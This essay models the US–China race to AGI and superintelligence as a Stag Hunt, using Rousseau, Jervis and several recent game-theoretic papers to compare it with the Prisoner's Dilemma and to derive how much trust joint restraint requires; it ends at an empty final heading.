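# Safe AGI as a Stag Hunt Between Rival States: The Risk of Restraint Alone and Ways to Secure Cooperation

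## The Stag Hunt and the choice between restraint and racing

The Stag Hunt, also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma, is a game in which both players do best by cooperating and each does worst by cooperating alone. Political scientists have long used it to explain why states that would all prefer to disarm keep their weapons. Several researchers now apply it to the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks, and ASI is AI that far exceeds human thinking.

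In that rivalry, each state can restrain itself or race. Restraint means developing AGI slowly enough to manage the risks, or not building it yet, while racing means developing it as fast as possible. Racing promises wealth and military power sooner, but it also makes it more likely that someone builds a system nobody can control, and such a failure would harm other countries too. A government may therefore be willing to go slowly only if its rival does too.

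### From Rousseau's hunters to a table of payoffs

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the original story in passing, in his *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. Some men are hunting a deer, and everyone understands that each must stay at his post. When a hare comes within reach of one of them, he goes after it "without scruple" and, once he has it, cares little that his companions have lost the deer. Rousseau was describing early humans, whom he thought almost incapable of planning ahead, so his hunter does not reason about the others.

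In the address *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) called Rousseau's stag hunt "a story that became a game" and noted how much Rousseau had left open, including what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer. To fill these gaps in the book of the same title that grew out of the address, Skyrms assumed that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what anyone else does. Skyrms also assumed that nobody can bring down a deer alone, that the chance of success rises sharply with the number of hunters, and that a deer is worth much more than a hare.

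With two players there are four possible outcomes. In the table below, state A's payoff comes first in each cell and state B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

The letters are standard in game theory: R is the reward for cooperating together, T the temptation to defect alone, P the punishment for defecting together, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. In a Stag Hunt, R is the highest and S the lowest, with T and P between them. In Skyrms's version, T and P are equal, because a hunter who chases a hare gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does. Writers who apply the game to states usually put T above P, since a state gains more from racing if its rival doesn't race too.

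Going through the cells one at a time shows where the players can settle. Suppose both restrain. A state that switches to racing moves from R down to T, so neither wants to switch. Suppose instead that both race. A state that switches to restraint moves from P down to S, so again neither wants to switch. In the two remaining cells one state restrains while the other races, and both regret it: the restrained state would rather have P than S, and the racing state would rather have R than T. A pair of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone is a Nash equilibrium. The Stag Hunt has two of them, joint restraint and joint racing. (There is a third in which both players choose at random with fixed odds, but it does not describe a policy that a government could announce.)

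Restraint is the best choice only if the other player also restrains, so it is not a dominant strategy, one that gives the best result whatever the other player does. This is why players who understand the game perfectly and are not greedy may still choose the hare. State A can see from the table that B would like to restrain if B expected A to restrain, but not what B expects. B may doubt A, or may believe that A doubts B, and in either case B will race and A should race too.

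The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium, and at least one does better. In a Stag Hunt, joint restraint is always the payoff-dominant equilibrium. When both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player should aim for if it thinks the other is equally likely to restrain or race.

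Which equilibrium is risk-dominant depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the stag is worth far more than the hare and a hunter who waits in vain only misses a meal, hunting the stag (joint restraint) is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. If the stag is worth only a little more and the hunter who waits in vain starves, hunting the hare (racing) is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players would hunt the stag even then, but Harsanyi withdrew this in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion. A government that knows something about its rival needs a finer measure, the confidence threshold, which is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which its own restraint is at least as good a choice as racing.

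### Three neighbouring games

Reordering the same four payoffs produces a different game. The table ranks each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for one state.

| Game | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | One restrains while the other races |
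| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Both race |

The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in the order of their top two payoffs, but swapping them removes the cooperative equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still prefers to race. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among learning AI agents, attributes defection in a Stag Hunt to fear, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma to both fear and greed.

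In Chicken, joint racing is the worst outcome for both states, so a state that is sure its rival will race does better to restrain itself. Each state therefore has a reason to appear committed to racing. In Deadlock, both states prefer joint racing to joint restraint, so negotiators have no basis for an agreement to restrain.

Which game two states are in depends on their payoffs, not on the subject matter. A LessWrong essay of August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates this with a nuclear weapons example whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Building the weapons costs 1, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from the other, so arming alone yields a net gain of 1. If both arm, each loses 1, and a state that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses 2. If neither arms, both stay at 0.

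Now suppose both states have the weapons and must decide whether to use them. Each can retaliate after an attack, though striking first weakens the retaliation. If its rival holds back, a state gets −2 by striking and 0 by holding back too, so it prefers to hold back. But if its rival is going to strike, it gets −4 by striking as well and −5 by holding back, so it prefers to strike. These payoffs change the game from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt.

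In a Stag Hunt, a government may be able to secure cooperation just by convincing its rival that it intends to cooperate. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs would also have to change, because the rival would still do better by defecting. Researchers disagree about which of the games fits AGI.

### Jervis and the states that would rather disarm

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the Stag Hunt to explain how states can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. He began with anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can make them keep their agreements. He then matched the hunters' preferences to those of governments. Governments most prefer that everyone disarm. Their second choice is to be armed while the others are not, their third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and their last is to be disarmed while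 the others are armed.

Jervis gives ordinary reasons why a hunter might expect another to give up his own first choice, which is to hunt the stag together. The other hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a rabbit when he sees one, or might distrust someone else in the party. Voicing these suspicions makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to think that the speaker is about to leave.

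Jervis found a government ranking its options in almost this way in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian–Afghan border. If only Britain built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no worse off than before. The memorandum favoured building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is the equivalent of both hunting the stag, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

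Jervis did not think international politics was only a Stag Hunt. A government that sincerely favours the status quo cannot bind its successors, a problem the hunters do not face. States also seek territory and resources beyond their borders to protect what they already have. And many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, which is the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off.

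Jervis thought that the security dilemma depends most on how badly a state fares when it alone shows restraint, the payoff S. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what they do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could likewise wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions before dealing with it. Austria had strong powers on all sides and would have been in grave danger by then, so it wanted to police its neighbours' internal affairs in advance.

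American officials had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb, disagreeing about the size of S, the payoff for restraint when the rival races. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain".

According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side's expectation that the other will cooperate rises. These conditions follow from the table.

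### The hunt in the race to AGI

In the AGI case, the stag is the safe outcome that neither state can secure alone. The hare is what a state can gain soon by developing AGI quickly. The hunter left at his post is the state that showed restraint while its rival did not.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), includes a version of its model in which two countries choose their pace over repeated rounds, and AGI may or may not arrive in each one. Until it does, both countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI, and the size of those returns depends on who is racing. These returns are the most literal form of the hare, because they are available now, while the stag may be years away.

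Writers differ, however, on what the stag represents. For some it is an agreement not to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes it as the United States and China both declining to develop ASI while ordinary AI development continues. The LessWrong essay takes the same view, and in its model nothing happens if nobody builds.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the stag represents careful development of AGI. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, and that each of two rival states chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. If both choose the baseline, each has an even chance of being first, and AGI arrives without the added danger of racing. One state still comes second, so this kind of joint restraint would do little to reassure a government that could not accept that outcome.

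Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fall somewhere between the two. They write about a moratorium on ASI, and one of the four "worlds" in their model, called Trust, is a Stag Hunt in which both states prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone. Yet their formal model assumes that safety reduces capability, and a leading state that pauses can keep a high probability of winning, so a pause in the model looks more like slow building than a ban. The distinction matters when drafting an agreement, because any ASI project would breach a ban, while under an agreement to build carefully, projects are allowed and a breach depends on how a state runs them.

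The story fits badly in one important respect, because Rousseau's deserter deprives his companions of the deer but does not turn on them afterwards. Katzke and Futerman assume that ASI would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to undermine even a nuclear deterrent, leaving the state that waited at its rival's mercy. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table matches their text only if the second player's number comes first in each cell.) They give the lone racer just 2 because they think even winning is dangerous, since the race could provoke a war, the system could escape control, and whoever commanded it could overthrow democracy at home.

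From this they suggest, optimistically, that two states that could show each other they were reliably rational would have enough reason to trust an arms control agreement. The Stag Hunt alone does not support this, because a rational state races when it expects its rival to race. Evidence that a rival is rational therefore does not show which equilibrium it expects. The agreement has to give each state reason to expect the other to show restraint.

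A racing state can also unintentionally harm the one that waits. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a single accelerating country is enough to expose both to the danger of a risky AGI, and Roussel and colleagues likewise treat loss of control as a public harm. This makes racing less attractive, since the racer is harmed too. But under the RAND assumptions, a state that restrains alone faces the same danger as if it had raced, and has a smaller chance of finishing first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

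In another respect the story is too bleak, because Skyrms's lone hunter has no chance of catching a deer. In the RAND model, a state that restrains itself alone still has some chance, below one half, of reaching AGI first, and it gets some benefit from adopting the technology if it comes second.

Some scholars doubt that the Stag Hunt is very useful for studying states. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority.

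## Deciding which game the rivals are playing

Joint racing is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and the Stag Hunt, so seeing two states race does not show which game they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to a room of chess champions playing as hard as they can when all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess does not make it a chess tournament. Grace also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents, so the other cities' hurry is a poor reason to want the biggest horse.

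A government can find out which game it is in by asking what it would do if it were certain its rival would show restraint. If the government would still race, it ranks T above R and is in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Deadlock. If it would show restraint too, it ranks R above T and is in a Stag Hunt, provided it would race against a rival that raced.

Public arguments about AI often focus on what happens if we stop and they don't. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, which objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection compares P with S, and P is higher in all three games. This is a good reason not to restrain alone, but it doesn't settle whether a government should turn down joint restraint.

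### The crossover between the two games

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies this test in a small model. It responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI because building the system and "firing" it are the same action. Ash concluded that a state should keep building unless it thinks the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

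In the model, both states get 0 if neither builds ASI. If one builds it and keeps control, the builder gains W and the other state loses W. With probability q, the builder loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe worth −D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. For each state, the gain from winning and the loss from losing cancel out on average, which leaves only the risk of catastrophe. The last two columns of the table show the payoffs when W is 1 and D is 9.

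| Outcome for one state | Payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone (T) | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race (P) | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Restrain alone (S) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5% the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and at 20% they form a Stag Hunt. The game changes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as joint restraint:

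(1 − q)W − qD = 0, which gives q = W / (W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%, roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The crossover stays where it is even if losing the race would be much worse than winning it would be good. Suppose the loser loses L instead of W. A state that races alone cannot lose the race, and if neither state races there is no race to lose, so L appears in neither T nor R. L changes only the other two payoffs. With q at 20% and L at three times W, joint racing falls from −1.80 to −2.60 and restraint alone from −2.60 to −4.20, while racing alone stays at −1.00. A government that greatly fears losing therefore has reason to demand more assurance before it restrains itself, but no more reason to race if it is sure its rival will restrain itself too.

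This applies even to the most extreme version of the fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials may reason about AI as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. In the LessWrong model, a government that thought this way would set L equal to D, and its crossover would still be W / (W + D).

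A state's odds of winning do not affect the crossover either, but they can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Deadlock. Suppose D is 9W and a state thinks it has a 75% chance of winning if both race. If it also puts the chance of losing control below about 5%, it prefers joint racing to joint restraint and would not want any agreement its rival could offer.

The model is more sensitive to the assumption that joint restraint is worth 0. If it is worth r instead, the crossover moves to (W − r) / (W + D). Ordinary AI might keep making both countries richer during a ban on ASI, and if that were worth half as much as winning, the crossover would fall from 10% to 5%. On the other hand, a commenter on the essay suggested that for an individual leader, getting ASI quickly could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a leader would count a long pause as a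 loss, and if the loss were half of W, the crossover would rise to 15%.

The test also assumes that the rival's restraint is certain and lasting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay, doubts that it could last, because either side could too easily break out of an agreement. He is questioning whether joint restraint would be stable, so his objection does not settle which game the states would be playing if restraint held.

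Two other models produce the same switch in different ways. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, it comes from raising the harm both states would suffer from risky AGI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms, though they say the model may also fit the United States and China. Each advance raises a firm's future profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the gain, a firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. When the risk is relatively high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

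As the technology advances, the risk catches up with the gain, so the same two firms can begin in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma and end in a Stag Hunt. A government that was right to refuse a pause could therefore be wrong to refuse one later, even if its values had not changed.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a third possibility. In its model, firms choose their speed and can pause and resume, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Only the leading firm's system creates risk, so that firm can reduce the risk by pausing alone.

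In the LessWrong model, a state that restrains alone does nothing to reduce the danger, so this third case appears only when catastrophe is certain. The essay's author notes in the comments that it would cover a range of probabilities if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. How much one state can do for its own safety therefore matters as much as the overall level of risk.

### Can the argument for racing defeat itself?

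Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are playing a Stag Hunt without estimating the chance of losing control. They take their premises from people who want the United States to race, including that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises, but they give three reasons why anyone who accepts them should also accept that a race would be extremely dangerous.

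The most immediate danger is war. If ASI could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the ASI was built. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state might avoid such an attack.

- The rival might not realise what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no reason to race against it.
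- The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away.
- The rival might hold off because it expected to win. But then the race would be very close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Espionage presents a similar problem. The rival can keep up by stealing the research, but if it can't steal it, it has more reason to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is and discuss only how the premise affects it. If a system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces escaped, it would threaten the state that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for other states to catch up, and at that speed researchers would have very little time to develop ways to control it.

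The last danger is that whoever controlled the system could overpower people at home as well as enemies abroad. With it, a company, a project leader or a part of the security services could carry out a coup far more easily, so a race to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship might end democracy at home.

If we read the numbers in their payoff table in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, a state would get 2 for restraining alone and only 1 for joint racing. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, and trust would be unnecessary. That contradicts their statement that each player would defect if the other did.

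The danger of war strengthens their case more than the numbers indicate. It is greatest for a state that races alone, because its rival has no project of its own and must either stop the racer or submit. This lowers T, the payoff for racing alone, which determines which game the rivals are playing. But it is hard to say how large the danger is. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research, but they add that either might risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

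Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state builds ASI despite knowing the danger. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of an ASI it builds. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because restraint is riskier. If it were sure that China would not build, it would not build either. This is a Stag Hunt in which the United States needs to be at least 90% confident of China's restraint.

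The example leaves out any gain from winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, which political scientists call defensive realism. This amounts to setting W near zero in the LessWrong model, and then almost any chance of catastrophe produces a Stag Hunt. For a government that wants ASI for wealth or dominance, W is substantial, so it has to weigh that gain against the danger.

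*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner of the race might not gain the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume, and that racing is therefore in nobody's interest. Together the two papers seem to leave no good case for racing, because a decisive advantage would make the race too dangerous and anything less would be too small a prize.

But a government could hold a view between the two, expecting a large economic and military advantage short of dominance and a small chance of losing control. With W at 1, D at 9 and q at 5%, these beliefs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state can seek a general lead in AI without racing to ASI, and that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

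### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues give the most detailed account of when restraint is the better choice. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and an uncontrolled ASI gives both states a payoff of −C. W ranges from 0, where the winner has no advantage, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C can exceed 1, which means the harm from losing control can be greater than the benefit of a safe win.

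Who wins also depends on the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, and on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, a small advantage in speed almost guarantees victory. A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, so its safety level, s, is 0.85.

The model has two thresholds for each state. When its rival pauses, a state should pause too if

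C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (its chance of losing if both pause) − 1,

where B, equal to (1 − s) / σ, is the boost from racing. When its rival races, a state should still pause if

C ≥ sW / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (its chance of losing if both pause) − 1.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following values in the three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
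|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C at least 1.6 | C at least 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C at least 0.8 | C at least 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C at least 0.8 | C at least 5.9 |

Between the two values in each row, the game is a Stag Hunt. Below the lower value, both states race. Above the higher value, pausing is best whatever the rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. In the first setting, a joint moratorium serves both states' interests once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but each state must trust the other to pause until the ratio reaches almost nine.

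The lower thresholds are modest because racing alone improves a state's chance of winning fairly little. In the first setting, a state has a 50% chance if both pause and an 82% chance if it races alone, so it gains 32 percentage points but accepts the added danger. With σ at 0.2, it gains only 18 points. In the LessWrong model, by contrast, a state that races alone is certain to be first.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, and a higher σ only makes the result depend less on speed. The finding that uncertainty favours a pause therefore applies to governments that doubt a sprint would help them win, not to those that suspect nobody will ever build ASI.

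Unequal states have different thresholds. Suppose the frontrunner's lead is twice the boost a racer gets from cutting safety, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The frontrunner then has a 95% chance of winning if both pause, and it should pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard has a 5% chance, which it can raise to 18% by racing. Since a racer endangers anyone only if it wins, racing adds less than three percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe. The laggard therefore races unless C is at least about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion, in which the moratorium depends on the laggard.

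Several assumptions may make pausing look better than it is, above all the assumption that a pause removes the whole risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on expert surveys, which they note are considerably uncertain. They also treat the contest as a single decision, although a state might pause for a while and then try to get ahead.

They argue that governments are moving towards the threshold because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence shows widespread concern, but not that any government thinks C is high enough. The same researchers concede in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, that current investment and rhetoric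 suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than cost from racing.

### Why leaders might still face a Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest objection is that leaders may think the risk is low, and expert estimates do not rule this out. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%, but they use 15% for a wider class of catastrophes. If D is nine times W, the first figure gives a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second a Stag Hunt, so two well-informed governments could read the same surveys and disagree about which game they are playing.

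Many officials may never consult the surveys. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and they see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration. They quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which mentions winning but not the risk of disaster.

Leaders may also think the prize is enormous. The reader who raised life extension pointed out that the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe to advance its own values, a gain that might outweigh the loss from a catastrophe. If W were twice D, the crossover would be at 67%. The same reader doubted that real decision-makers think in such terms, and the essay's author doubted that government leaders take life extension into account. But when q is small, an ordinary military and economic advantage is enough to keep leaders in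 a Prisoner's Dilemma.

States may care more about their power relative to rivals than about shared interests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a Prisoner's Dilemma on this idea. In its model, each state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. Alignment work slows capability growth, so a state that slows down alone becomes less secure. Both states therefore cut alignment work to the minimum.

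The formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, so no level of danger can change the result. By the formula alone, two equal states would gain from racing together whenever ψ was below 1, which would make the game a Deadlock. The paper arrives at a dilemma only because it separately counts the risk to both states. Still, the formula may describe how some governments think. A state that cared only about its relative position would see no loss in a disaster that hurt both sides equally. For that state, D would be zero, and no chance of catastrophe short of certainty would create a Stag Hunt.

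A country's payoffs can also differ from those of the people who decide for it. Roussel and colleagues point out that American governments face elections every four years, so a policy that helps a party keep power can hurt the country later. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. A leader who expects to carry out the kind of coup that Katzke and Futerman describe could even see it as a benefit of winning the race, though it would be a disaster for the public.

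In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues most directly against the idea that danger restrains states. In Tan's analysis, the first state to deploy AGI takes most or all of the prize, but both it and the state that follows suffer if the system escapes control. Because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, it does not affect a state's choice between leading and following.

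For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 12.5. But if a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. If the loss from a catastrophe is 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so a greater danger widens the region without delaying anyone.

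The result worsens if each state thinks itself safer than its rival. Suppose a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, keeping the rival from deploying first is worth 10. That fully offsets the downside of deploying, so the state would deploy for any prize, however small. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

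Tan's cancellation also occurs in the LessWrong model. Joint racing is worth −qD and restraint alone is worth −(1 − q)W − qD, so the catastrophe term, −qD, cancels when a state compares them. But this comparison, between P and S, applies when the rival is already racing. It does not show that a state would race against a rival that held back. Tan draws the same distinction, writing that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default.

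Tan explains why states in a Stag Hunt can find it hard to stop racing once they have started, even as the danger grows. For a government that believes the race has begun, the situation is as discouraging as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the government could still choose differently if its beliefs about the rival changed.

### When each state sees a different game

Two rivals may see the game differently. Suppose both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but state A puts the chance of losing control at 20% and state B at 5%. The LessWrong table then gives their payoffs. B gets 0.50 by racing alone and 0 from joint restraint, so it races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, because it gets −1.80 from joint racing and −2.60 from restraint alone. Joint racing is the only equilibrium, although both states would prefer joint restraint.

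A cannot solve this by proving its good intentions, because B would race even if it trusted A. B would restrain if racing alone carried a penalty of more than 0.50, or if new evidence raised its estimate of the risk above 10%. A might therefore achieve more by sharing its safety research than by giving assurances. But B would have some reason to doubt that research, since a state that wants its rival to slow down gains by exaggerating the danger.

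A state can do worse by misjudging its rival's view of the game. If A wrongly thinks that B also sees a Stag Hunt, A may restrain itself while B races and get −2.60, its worst outcome. If both see a Stag Hunt but each thinks the other sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, they race when both could have stopped.

States are more likely to make such mistakes when each believes it is more careful than its rival. Whether a state expects to gain by racing alone depends on q, its estimate of its own chance of losing control. If each state puts its own chance at 5% and the other's at 20%, each faces a Prisoner's Dilemma but thinks its rival should see a Stag Hunt. Each may then mistake the other's refusal to stop for hostility, when the other is only confident in its own engineers.

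In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh analyse how such doubts affect two firms that would each stop if the other did. Each firm thinks its rival may never stop, and finds out only after a delay if it has. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Two states in a Stag Hunt can therefore fail to cooperate just because each suspects that the other is playing a different game. How much trust they need depends on what each would lose by restraining alone.

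## Calculating the cost of restraint alone

Two states in a Stag Hunt can need very different amounts of trust, because the confidence threshold depends on the size of their payoffs as well as the ranking. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is simple enough to show the calculation in full. It uses letters for the payoffs, so the numbers in the running example below are illustrations, not estimates.

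### The RAND model

In the basic version, each state chooses its pace once, without seeing the other's choice. The state that develops AGI first receives A, for the benefits of developing and using it, and the other receives B from adopting it later. Each has an even chance of being first unless only one accelerates. The careful state's chance then falls to x, which is between zero and one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The states have identical payoffs, and both know them.

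Suppose that A is 100, B is 40, x is 30% and c is 20.

| Outcome for one state | Chance of being first | Expected payoff | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 50% | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 |
| Race alone (T) | 1 − x | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 62 |
| Both race (P) | 50% | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 |
| Restrain alone (S) | x | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 38 |

A state that restrains itself alone gets the lowest payoff. It has a 30% chance of 100 and a 70% chance of 40, which average 58, and it loses the full 20 to a danger its rival created, leaving 38. If it had also raced, it would have lost the same 20 but had an even chance of being first, leaving 50.

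Racing raises a state's chance of being first by 20 percentage points whatever the rival does: from 50% to 70% against a careful rival, and from 30% to 50% against a racing one. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, so the extra chance is worth 12. In general, this gain from racing is

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Abraham and colleagues divide the model into two "worlds" by comparing g with c. If g is larger, a state prefers to race even against a careful rival, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is larger, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside joint racing. They call this second world a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a Stag Hunt. The running example falls in this world because g is 12 and c is 20. If c were only 10, racing alone would yield 72, compared with 70 for joint restraint, and the states would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

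### How much confidence restraint requires

Abraham and colleagues write that in the second world joint restraint is as stable as joint racing. Both are equilibria, but one may withstand much less doubt about what the rival will do. The RAND report does not calculate how much doubt each can withstand, though its payoff table contains everything needed for the calculation.

Let b be the probability that a government assigns to its rival's restraint. Its own restraint then has an expected payoff of bR + (1 − b)S, and racing has an expected payoff of bT + (1 − b)P. Restraint is at least as good when

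b(R − T) ≥ (1 − b)(P − S).

The left side is what a state loses by racing against a careful rival, weighted by the chance that the rival is careful. The right side is what it loses by restraining against a racing rival, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Solving for b gives the confidence threshold:

k = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In the running example, P − S is 12 and R − T is 8, so k is 12/20, or 60%. A government that thinks its rival equally likely to restrain or race expects 54 from restraint and 56 from racing, so it races. If it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is 60%, both choices are worth 57.2. At 80%, restraint is worth 63.6 and racing 59.6.

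The formula becomes much simpler with RAND's letters. P − S equals g, and R − T equals c − g, so

k = g / c.

Racing always brings the gain g. It causes the loss c only if the rival would have been careful, because otherwise both states suffer c anyway (the cancellation that Tan describes). A government should therefore restrain itself when c, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the rival being careful, is at least g.

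The boundary between RAND's two worlds is the point where k reaches 100%. Just past it, cooperation is possible but requires very high confidence. With c at 13, a state must be 92% sure that its rival will also show restraint. With c at 60, it needs to be only 20% sure. Joint restraint becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium only when c is more than twice g, or above 24 in the running example.

### Is imperfect trust enough?

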